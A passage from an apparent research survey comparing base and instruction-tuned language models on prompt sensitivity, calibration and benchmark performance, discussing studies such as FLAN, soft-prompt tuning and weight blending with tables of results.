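| Qwen3-14B | 1.555 | 1.425 | −0.130 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.642 | 1.580 | −0.062 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.699 | 1.587 | −0.112 |
| OLMoE-7B | 1.711 | 1.723 | +0.012 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.728 | 1.650 | −0.078 |

The tuned version is steadier than the base version in 14 of the 15 pairs, by 0.09 on average across all 15. The smallest gains depend on the threshold for a large interaction. Halving it makes the tuned version less steady in the Qwen1.5 pair too. The larger gains don't depend on the threshold.

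Most of the sensitivity remains after tuning. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the least sensitive of the 50 models, scores 1.268 out of a maximum of 2. Model size can matter more than tuning. Increasing the Llama 2 base model from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers its score by 0.21, while tuning the 7B model lowers it by only 0.025. Qin and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, tend to be more sensitive than ordinary models.

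Tuned models again had lower sensitivity on open-ended tasks from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions and responses. Their sensitivity was also lower when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or changed the order of the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from interactions between a few words. Interactions that involve more than two-thirds of the words were the least stable before tuning, and tuning hardly changed them. The same was true of larger models and of prompts with solved examples. Tuning may therefore help a model ignore surface details in simple associations without helping it handle complex combinations much more consistently.

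Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement to supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that a model learns the template's purpose from instruction data and can then focus on the question. But these models had completed post-training, so its later stages may also have contributed.

The result also depends on the measure. When Qin and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the models' final-layer activations under different templates, the tuned version was steadier in only 7 of the 15 pairs. They conclude that this measure is too coarse, partly because it contradicts the view that tuned models are more robust. That argument is circular if the aim is to test that view. Their better argument is that interactions add up to the model's output, whereas two sets of activations can differ a lot without changing the answer.

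### When tuning makes a model more sensitive

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, studied the supervised stage on its own. They used five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets: LIMA (about 1,000 carefully chosen examples), Alpaca-Cleaned (52,000 examples) and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2.

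The researchers gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 in the training objective, whereas ordinary tuning counts only the response tokens. They trained 525 models with different combinations, then measured POSIX on variants of 5,000 Alpaca-Cleaned prompts, with changes such as spelling errors, rewordings and different formats.

Ordinary tuning produced the steadiest model in 1 of the 15 combinations of base model and dataset. That is no worse than chance, because each combination had 35 weightings. If all of them were equally good, ordinary tuning would on average come first less than once in 15 combinations.

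Ordinary tuning often left a model more sensitive than its base model, including Llama-3-8B with all three datasets. Lower weights on the response tokens consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight on the responses makes a model overfit to common response patterns. They also found that ordinary tuning of three of the base models lowered the probability of the prompts but mostly not that of the responses. They think this may weaken the model's understanding of instructions.

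In an earlier study from 2023, Sun and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models valid instructions in wordings absent from their tuning data. The models consistently did worse on these, according to Sadrieh's summary. This shows that tuning doesn't remove sensitivity to wording, but not that the base models were steadier.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree even when the base model is the same. Qin and colleagues found one of their largest improvements in Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3-8B, while Chatterjee and colleagues found that the same base model became more sensitive when they tuned it themselves. The remaining possible explanations are the tuning recipe, the measure and the prompts.

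Chatterjee and colleagues trained for one to five passes over at most 150,000 examples and measured sensitivity after supervised tuning alone, whereas commercial developers generally use more varied data and continue with other kinds of post-training.

Sadrieh's experiments show that the variety of prompts in the tuning data can make a large difference to test results. Sadrieh tuned four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on tasks absent from the training data. In a separate test with the two smaller models, Sadrieh varied the number of templates per training dataset from one to about six. More templates generally raised the average score and the score with the worst template, and reduced the variation on individual examples. The first few additional templates helped most.

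When each dataset had only one template, the choice of template also mattered. Two versions of Qwen3-8B tuned with different templates differed by 8.4 points in average score. The experiment only compares ways of tuning, so it cannot show whether any of the tuned models was steadier than its base model.

Training a model on many wordings doesn't guarantee that it will respond to them in the same way. In Llama3.2-1B, Sadrieh found that different wordings of the same example pushed 57% of the trainable parameters in opposite directions. A training method that resolved these conflicts cut the variation on individual examples roughly in half in the two smaller models. It did little to narrow the gap between the best and worst templates.

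Confidence also affects the two measures differently. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word responses, and gives the first a probability of 60% under one prompt and 40% under a rewording. This adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to POSIX. Now suppose tuning doubles all of the model's log-odds, so the probabilities become 69% and 31%. The model still prefers the same response under each prompt, but the contribution to POSIX doubles to 0.81. The interaction measure would not change, because it depends only on relative sizes. If tuning makes models more confident, which the calibration results below support, POSIX could rise even if their answers stayed the same.

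The difference in prompts probably explains less. Qin and colleagues mainly changed punctuation and capital letters, while the POSIX test included spelling errors and rewordings. But tuned models also did better when Qin and colleagues tested paraphrases. In the POSIX test, the models tuned on Alpaca-Cleaned were tested on variants of prompts from their own tuning set, and may have come to depend on the original wording. However, Llama-3-8B also became more sensitive after tuning on the other two datasets.

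Different measures can give conflicting results for the same models. Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B version of Llama-2-chat to 0.156 for the 70B version. By Qin and colleagues' measure, the larger model is less sensitive, at 1.433 against 1.691. Running POSIX, output consistency and the interaction measure on the same base and tuned models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

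### Solved examples, answer options and chat templates

Solved examples in the prompt can provide some of the same benefit as tuning. Qin and colleagues added one, two or three solved examples to the two templates with the greatest zero-shot sensitivity. Sensitivity fell in every model they tested, and for most models the first example brought the largest drop. Some of the drop may have come from another change, because these prompts also began with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter, which the zero-shot templates lacked.

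If examples in the prompt and instruction tuning both teach the answer format, adding examples should shrink the gap between the base and tuned versions of a model. The accuracy results for released pairs fit this prediction. Solved examples closed most of the large zero-shot gaps on GSM8K, and the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 scored almost the same on exam prompts that included solved examples.

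Most of the evidence that tuned models are steadier comes from multiple-choice prompts. Cloze scoring removes the answer letters, which tuning can teach a model to use. Researchers have also made the opposite change, rewriting ARC and HellaSwag as multiple-choice tests to study the effect of practice with that format. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used a test close to cloze scoring on 41 base and tuned models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*.

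In each of the test's 192 passages, one person puts an object somewhere and another person moves it. In one passage, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the program compares the probabilities the model gives to "garage" and "fridge". In other passages, the first person watches the move and so knows the new location. Random guessing would be right half the time.

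The 41 models averaged 56.4%. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for model size and the amount of training text. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B shared the best score, 74.5%. People scored about 83%. In this format a base model only has to continue a story, so tuning can do little to improve the form of the answer.

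This format might also disadvantage tuned models, since they have learned to answer questions inside a chat template. Trott and colleagues therefore retested the 21 tuned models using each model's own chat template and a direct question such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. The average gain is small, although it is more than a quarter of the models' original margin over chance.

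The new prompts changed both the template and the form of the question, so the 2.6 points cannot be credited to the template alone. The assistant's turn began with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the program still compared the probabilities of the two places, so the test doesn't show how the models would have done if they had written their own answers.

No template is entirely neutral for comparing a tuned model with its base model. Using plain text for both keeps the prompt constant but takes the tuned model out of its usual setting. Using a chat template for the tuned model alone is closer to how people use it, but then the prompt differs as well as the model. In Qin and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, which used plain text for both, the tuned models were steadier even without their chat templates. Reporting results in both formats would show how much they depend on the template.

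Mizrahi and colleagues, whose results Sadrieh summarises, tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions, using more than 6.5 million test items in total. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Changing the scoring program can also shift scores a lot, as it did for LLaMA-65B on MMLU. A gap of two or three points between a base model and its tuned version, measured with one prompt and one scoring program, may therefore be weak evidence of which is better.

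### First-token probabilities and written answers

Even with a fixed prompt, a tuned model's most probable letter right after "Answer:" can differ from the answer it goes on to write, especially when the model doesn't usually begin its answers with a letter.

Suppose a tuned model's first token is "The" with a probability of 70%, "Based" with 20%, "C" with 6% and "B" with 3%. The program that compares letters records C. The model, however, will usually write a sentence or two first and may then conclude "so the answer is B". The total probability that it answers B is the sum over all the responses that lead to B:

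P(answer is B) = Σ P(response), over all responses that end up choosing B.

Fewer than a tenth of the responses here start with an answer letter, and the first-token comparison reflects only those. In the rest, the model writes other text before choosing a letter, and that text can change its choice. For example, if the model does a calculation first, the letter's probability afterward may be very different from its probability at the start.

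Tuning makes this situation more likely. A base model prompted with several solved questions is likely to continue with a letter. A tuned model has learned to produce complete responses, many of which begin with an explanation or a polite phrase. Its training does not require the first-token probabilities of A to D to be in the right order unless its data include many responses that start with a letter. Tuning on such data would bring the two readings closer together. Starting the assistant's turn with "The answer is" would also do this, but it may prevent the model from reasoning first.

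The way a program reads the answer also affects how consistent a model appears across prompt templates. Sadrieh scored the same models both by comparing their written text with a reference answer and by choosing the possible answer with the highest probability. With the second method, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for all four base models and their tuned versions. For Qwen3-8B, most training methods became statistically indistinguishable.

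The ranking method is less sensitive to prompt changes because the right option only has to stay slightly ahead of the others, even though the model may start its written answer differently, change its form or stop following the instruction. A ceiling effect may also contribute, since strong models came close to full marks. Testing written answers has problems too, including graders that reject correct answers, as on Math-500. But chatbot users see written answers, so a claim that a chatbot is reliable for them should be tested on written answers.

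If an evaluator ranks answer options for the base model but reads the tuned model's answer from its generated text, some of the difference in measured consistency will come from the scoring method. Scoring both models both ways would separate this effect from a real difference between them.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A model's confidence is the probability that it gives its chosen answer. With the answers grouped by confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

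ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and the last two terms are the average accuracy and confidence in that group.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, and it gets 45 right, or 75%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 50%, and it gets 22 right, or 55%. Its calibration error is

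0.60 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.55 − 0.50| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

Another model might give the same answers with average confidences of 76% and 54%, and its error would be only 0.01. Both models have an accuracy of 67%, so a benchmark table would show no difference between them.

GPT-4 was an early example of tuning that changed confidence more than accuracy. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base model was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU and that post-training made its calibration much worse. Average exam scores hardly changed. Post-training included supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show which one worsened calibration.

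Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, show that supervised tuning can be enough. They tuned three base models on three instruction datasets and tested them on GlobalMMLU, which has MMLU questions in 42 languages. The program scaled the probabilities of the four options to add up to one.

The table gives the results for English. The last column shows the calibration error when the researchers added label smoothing, a change to the training objective.

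| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none (base) | 46.1% | 0.032 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 51.1% | 0.249 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 52.9% | 0.311 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tülu 3 | 50.0% | 0.174 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | none (base) | 57.6% | 0.022 | – |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 54.4% | 0.234 | 0.158 |
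| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 59.0% | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Mistral 7B | Tülu 3 | 57.8% | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none (base) | 60.3% | 0.020 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 61.1% | 0.135 | 0.080 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 62.7% | 0.074 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 | 60.9% | 0.092 | 0.049 |

Without label smoothing, calibration error rises in all nine cases, to between 3 and 11 times the base model's level. Tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the Tülu 3 data raises its accuracy by only 0.6 points, while its calibration error more than quadruples. Gemma 2 2B gains 4 to 7 points in accuracy, but its confidence rises much more. Averaged over all 42 languages, Llama's accuracy stays within a point of the base model's 43.1%, while its calibration error rises from 0.023 to between 0.071 and 0.162.

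The models also became overconfident in languages absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, accuracy stayed about the same but confidence increased. Huang and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which earlier work had linked to poor calibration, but they did not test this explanation.

Tuning sometimes improves calibration. On MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual test with up to ten options, Mistral 7B's average calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning on OpenHermes and to 0.129 after tuning on Tülu 3, but rose to 0.197 after tuning on Alpaca. Base models are not always well calibrated either. The Mistral and Llama base models had high errors on this test, at 0.150 and 0.143.

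Tuning can raise a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. If tuning doubles the differences between the log-probabilities, the new probabilities are about 69%, 25%, 3% and 3%. The first option still has the highest probability, so the score is the same. If the base model was right in 50% of such cases, the tuned model is also right in 50% of them, but it is much more confident.

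The training objective encourages this because it rewards the model for putting all of its probability on the exact token in the example response. With the setting used in the table, label smoothing gives the correct token 90% of the target probability and splits the remaining 10% equally among all possible tokens. It reduced the calibration error in all nine English cases and changed accuracy by at most one point. Trained on OpenHermes with label smoothing, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower calibration error than its base model, 0.014 against 0.020, and still had higher accuracy. At least some of the damage to calibration therefore comes from how developers train on instruction data rather than from the data themselves.

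These figures describe the probabilities of the listed options, which may not match a tuned model's confidence in an answer it writes after reasoning. An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, but Huang and colleagues note that researchers don't yet understand how far to trust such numbers.

Developers can also correct the probabilities after training with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for all the options by one number, chosen using separate questions with known answers. In the example with four options, dividing by two would restore the original probabilities. Tuning rarely changes the scores by the same factor on every question, so one number can correct general overconfidence but not every error in the model's confidence.

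## Experiments on what instruction tuning adds

Comparing released base and tuned models shows how much scores change after post-training, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have tuned models themselves while varying one part of the process, or replaced the tuning with methods that need little or no training. On many tasks, a few solved examples, a better prompt or very little training recovers most of the gain, so the base model could probably do those tasks already. These substitutes leave a larger gap on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Long reinforcement learning can also add skills that written prompts barely recover.

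### FLAN and its held-out tasks

The method goes back largely to *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), a Google paper that introduced FLAN, a tuned version of a base model with 137 billion parameters. The researchers sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Some templates reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

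To test FLAN on a type of task, Wei and colleagues tuned a separate model without any datasets of that type. They also left out closely related types, so the model they tested on natural language inference had not been tuned on paraphrase detection either. This is much stricter than leaving out only the test dataset, and it rules out most training on the test task during tuning. FLAN could still learn general behaviors, such as picking an answer from a list of options.

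The table gives some of the results. All figures are percentages except those for translation, which are BLEU scores. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
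| WMT'14 | French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| MRPC | paraphrase detection | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| ANLI R1 | inference | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| StoryCloze | choosing a story's ending | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

FLAN beats the zero-shot base model on every row, often by a wide margin. In the first three rows, a few solved examples bring the base model to within a point of FLAN. The base model could evidently already do the trivia and French tasks, but the zero-shot prompt didn't elicit those abilities. In the last three rows, FLAN still leads by 5 to 9 points. Some of that lead may come from the prompts, because the base model received prompts written for GPT-3, while FLAN received instructions and a list of the options.

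Tuning did little for tasks that resemble pre-training text. Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with the base model on seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution, most of which require the model to complete a sentence or passage. By their count, FLAN did better on only three. On HellaSwag, for example, the base model scored 57.0% and FLAN scored 56.4%. They concluded that instructions are largely redundant when the test has the same form as pre-training.

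### Removing the instructions from FLAN's tuning data

FLAN's improvement might have come from training on many tasks rather than from the instructions. To check this, Wei and colleagues tuned one version on inputs and outputs alone, such as "The dog runs." followed by its French translation, and another with the task and dataset names before each input. They tested both with ordinary instructions on four held-out task clusters.

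FLAN averaged 55.2, the version with task names 46.6 and the bare version 37.3. The base model's zero-shot scores on the same datasets, averaged the same way, come to about 38, so fine-tuning without instructions added nothing overall, and naming the task gave about half of FLAN's gain. The bare version was at a disadvantage because the test prompts contained instructions and its training data did not. That kind of mismatch doesn't seem to explain the result for the version with task names, which averaged only 47.0 when the test prompts used names too.

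Scores on held-out task clusters also generally rose as the researchers added clusters to the tuning data, and using more datasets per cluster added almost 10 points. Extra templates for the same dataset hardly helped, although Sadrieh found that they clearly helped much smaller models.

Model size made an even bigger difference. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models of 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models used up their capacity learning the 40 or so tasks in the tuning data. Many small models released since have gained from tuning, but their developers rarely hold out whole types of task, so those gains don't contradict FLAN's result.

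### The elicitation account

One explanation for these patterns is that tuning mostly draws out what the model learned in pre-training and makes it more reliable. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". One of its examples is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers improved the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged.

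An older version of the idea is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" from the 2023 paper that introduced LIMA, the set of about 1,000 examples. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, while tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. Interconnects accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a lot but rejects the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write long chains of thought, which raise its scores on many reasoning tests. In this view, tuning does more than change a model's style, because it can turn a rare behaviour into the model's normal one.

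Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, offer one reason a test might miss a base model's ability. They borrow the idea of task demands from child psychology, where a child may fail a test because the question is confusing. A researcher can test word prediction, for instance, by reading off the probability of the next word or by asking the model, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" The second method also requires the model to understand the question. The more demanding method gave lower scores on analogies, trick questions, word prediction and grammar, and scores fell most in models with fewer parameters or less training.

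If the elicitation account is right, a substitute for instruction tuning that contains little new information should recover most of the gain, and researchers have tried several such substitutes.

### Tuning on answers alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from LIMA and trained two base models on the responses alone. They also tried training on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles. They compared each model's answers to general requests with those of the same base model after ordinary tuning on LIMA. A language model judged which answer was better, with a correction for length, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

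| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone left the models only 6 or 7 points short of equality. Training on narrow tasks recovered less, but except for the chess model, which nearly always produced chess moves, the models could still do more than the task they had practised. When asked how the US states got their names, for example, the poetry model answered in ordinary prose.

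Hewitt and colleagues ran a further test that suggests why this works. They gave each model an instruction and compared the probability of the instruction's real response with that of a response to some other instruction. The Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the real response 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models could already match responses to instructions, but they gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either response.

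Hewitt and colleagues even got a similar effect with no training at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token w, given the text so far x, by a probability from a few hand-written rules:

P(w | x) = P_base(w | x) · P_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules make the response more likely to end as it grows longer, penalise tokens that it already contains, and change the probabilities of 15 tokens throughout. Some of these were words such as "I" and "We", with which the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Dropping any one of them cut the figure to between 10% and 16%.

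These results would be less surprising if the models had already seen instruction data in pre-training. OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any in the version that Hewitt and colleagues used, and that version behaved much like Llama, but chatbot text from the web is harder to rule out.

These findings seem to conflict with FLAN, where removing the instructions eliminated the gain. The type of response probably explains much of the difference. A model can learn what a helpful reply looks like from a full answer about how to make tiramisu, but very little from a bare label such as "positive". The tests also differ. A judge can reward any sensible reply to an open request, while FLAN's tests usually required one particular answer. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) removed either the task description or the solved example from the tuning data.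 Hewitt and colleagues report that performance fell less than expected.

A win rate is also weak evidence of benchmark accuracy. The rule-based model often wrote coherent answers that didn't address the question well, and the rules cannot have taught it any facts or maths.

### Prompts that suit a base model

*BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) looked for better ways to test base models without changing the models themselves. A typical prompt for a tuned model describes it as an expert and includes instructions to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The paper's "light-instruction" prompt looks more like a textbook page, with several worked examples under the headings "Problem:" and "Solution:", followed by the new problem. The program stops the model as soon as it writes "Problem:" again, because a base model often goes on to generate another question.

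The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks and one logic benchmark, in per cent. All six models are base models.

| Model | Instruction prompt | Instruction prompt, with examples | Light prompt, no examples | Light prompt, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
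| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

The Llama and Gemma models gain 32 to 45 points, but only with both the lighter wording and the examples. The Qwen models already do well with the instruction prompt and gain much less. This fits the evidence that Qwen's pre-training included instruction data.

The light prompt helped the model solve more problems, as well as making its answers easier to read. Luan and colleagues rescored some of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with a language model as the judge, which should be less strict about format than a fixed rule. On CMath, a set of Chinese primary-school problems, the model still scored only 22.7% with the instruction prompt, compared with 53.9% with the light prompt. On Gaokao2023EN, which has harder exam problems, it scored 4.9% with the instruction prompt and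 24.4% with the light prompt. The model often failed to work out the answer at all with the instruction prompt, so better answer extraction would not have shown what it could do.

How much of a gap remains to the tuned versions is less clear. Luan and colleagues describe the Llama base models' new scores on CMath and CollegeMath as comparable to those of the tuned models, but they plot the tuned scores without listing them. Their main measure is whether the base and tuned versions rank models in the same order. For n models, Kendall's rank correlation is

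τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1,

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The six Llama models form 15 pairs. On CMath, the light prompt raised the number of matching pairs from 11 to 14, and τ from 0.467 to 0.867. Across the six benchmarks, it raised average τ from 0.412 to 0.778. But these models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so a sensible test should rank most of them correctly. When Luan and colleagues tuned 16 checkpoints of their own small models on identical data, the prompt raised average τ only from 0.073 to 0.261. It is therefore much less useful for choosing between similar base models.

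For multiple-choice tests, BOSE uses fill-in-the-blank scoring, a form of cloze scoring, mainly to make scores steadier early in training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between training step and MMLU-Pro score rose from 0.382 to 0.778. Luan and colleagues did not test whether this scoring brings base and tuned rankings closer together.

### Ten trained vectors in place of tuning

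A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors that a developer trains directly and adds to the input, so it doesn't have to correspond to any words. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) use a soft prompt to teach a model the format of a benchmark. They freeze the model and train only ten vectors for 80 steps, using about 640 examples from the benchmark's training questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the vectors amount to roughly 0.0006% of the parameters.

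A companion article by Erkan, published by the company Aleph Alpha, illustrates the problem with a GSM8K question about seashells. The base model correctly works out that the answer is 16 but doesn't write it after the four hash signs that the scorer looks for. It then repeats the question and answers 8. With the soft prompt, it writes 16 after the hash signs and stops.

The researchers tested seven models on seven datasets and tracked format and knowledge separately. With a soft prompt, the base models followed the required format between 90% and 100% of the time, while their knowledge accuracy stayed flat. Their benchmark scores rose to levels comparable to those of their post-trained versions, leaving a smaller gap than a plain prompt or three solved examples did. Their scores also better predicted how the post-trained models would rank. Before the soft prompt, one ranking of the base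 models was about 11 swaps of neighbouring models away from the post-trained order, compared with an average of 10.5 for a random ordering of seven models.

The method itself involves a small amount of training on the test task. Erkan and colleagues kept the training short so that the model would have little chance to learn the subject, and the flat knowledge scores suggest that it learned little. But on open-ended questions, their judge counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. A base model that gives several answers may get credit for a lucky one, and this could hide a real improvement once the model learns to give a single answer.

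Post-trained models can also gain from soft prompts, so giving one only to the base model may make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Weaker tuning and better few-shot scores

If tuning mostly makes a model easier to use, it might also cost the model something. Irsoy and colleagues tested this in 18 open models by blending the weights of the base and tuned versions:

W(λ) = W_base + λ · (W_tuned − W_base).

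At λ = 0 this is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned one. The researchers varied λ in steps of one-eighth and tested each blend on 21 classic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, always with solved examples in the prompt. They also measured how often a judge preferred each blend's replies to open-ended requests over GPT-4's. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the difference in win rate between the best blend and the tuned model, in percentage points.

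| Model | Base score | Tuned score | Best blend | λ of best blend | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 6/8 | −4.0 |

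Across all 18 pairs, the base models average 59.4 and the tuned models 59.1, and each type scores higher in nine pairs. Tuning made almost no difference on average with solved examples and a choice of scoring methods. The prompts were plain text, which may have favoured the base models somewhat.

The best blend was never the fully tuned model, and in 17 of the 18 cases it beat the base model too. So tuning must have added something useful even to models whose overall score it lowered. Irsoy and colleagues suggest that full tuning can make a model forget some of its pre-training or give overly long answers. The improvements are small, at most 2.5 points over the better of the base and tuned models, and choosing the best of nine settings on the test data slightly exaggerates them.

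Larger models can often keep most of the benefit without losing much of their ability to follow instructions. In Llama-2 70B, a blend with λ = 5/8 improved the few-shot score by 5.9% relative to the tuned model, while its win rate fell by at most 1% in relative terms.

Another drawback is worse calibration, which also appears in Gemma 3 models. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), the 4B and 12B models' calibration error on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.02 to more than 0.5 after post-training, while their accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

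### Evidence that post-training adds ability

The main alternative to the elicitation account is that post-training teaches specific skills. Supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct-2, a maths dataset that kept improving scores as it grew to 14.3 million instructions. If tuning only had to reveal the right format, a few thousand should have been enough. Interconnects argues that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can do better. It accepts that models can learn new skills in post-training, but notes the difficulty of showing that a skill was absent from pre-training.

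Results from reinforcement learning give the opposing case more support. In the repeated-sampling tests, some trained models kept their lead over their base versions when both got many attempts, and training let models solve more instances of one logic puzzle. Distilled reasoning models, which learn from a stronger model's worked solutions, also keep a lead after every model is trained on the test task.

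In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning without changing the model's weights. They used 23 combinations of model and task in maths, coding and multi-step computer work. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern only the later reinforcement learning stage. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-Swallow-8B's maths score from 63.7% to 83.0%, and Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, from 24.9% to 44.1%.

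Zhang and colleagues froze each starting model and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on correct solutions from its reinforcement-trained version. The soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain in 22 of the 23 cases. Qwen3-Swallow-8B reached 82.3% and Qwen3-32B 45.7%. These are the best scores among the prompts they evaluated. Some of the original gains were tiny. One was 1.4 points, or about seven of 500 tasks, so the percentage recovered means little in that case.

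For one maths model, the researchers measured the gap between the starting model's token probabilities and those of the reinforcement-trained version. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check them closed at most 2.1%.

This result favours elicitation in that the frozen weights were enough to produce the new behaviour. But the soft prompt had to learn that behaviour from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. For vectors of the same length, it also has about 25 times as many trained parameters as the ten-vector version. An evaluator comparing the two models with ordinary prompts would correctly find that the reinforcement-trained one can do more.

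### Which tasks fit which account

The idea that instruction tuning elicits abilities the base model already has fits best where solved examples in the prompt close the gap between the base and tuned models, as they did for sentiment, trivia and translation in FLAN's tests. It mostly fits school maths too, where a textbook-like prompt produced large gains. Tuning has little to elicit on sentence completion, because an ordinary prompt already suits the base model.

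In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, instruction tuning helped more with inference and word meaning than with finding a missing name in a passage. They trained ten-vector soft prompts for both FLAN and its base model, and left the task clusters related to each test out of FLAN's instruction tuning. With only 32 training examples per task, the base model averaged 64 on eight language tasks and FLAN averaged 78. With the full training sets, the gap shrank to 8 points. The two models were almost level on ReCoRD, which asks for a missing name in a news passage, with 84.8% for the base model and 85.1% for FLAN. FLAN led by 91.7% to 82.0% on RTE, an inference test, and by 74.0% to 54.9% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing would score 50% on WiC.

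Tuning on other tasks may have taught FLAN a general skill in comparing sentences. It may also have made the model easier to steer with a soft prompt, in which case ten vectors were too few for the base model. Training all the weights of both versions on the same task data would help distinguish these explanations.

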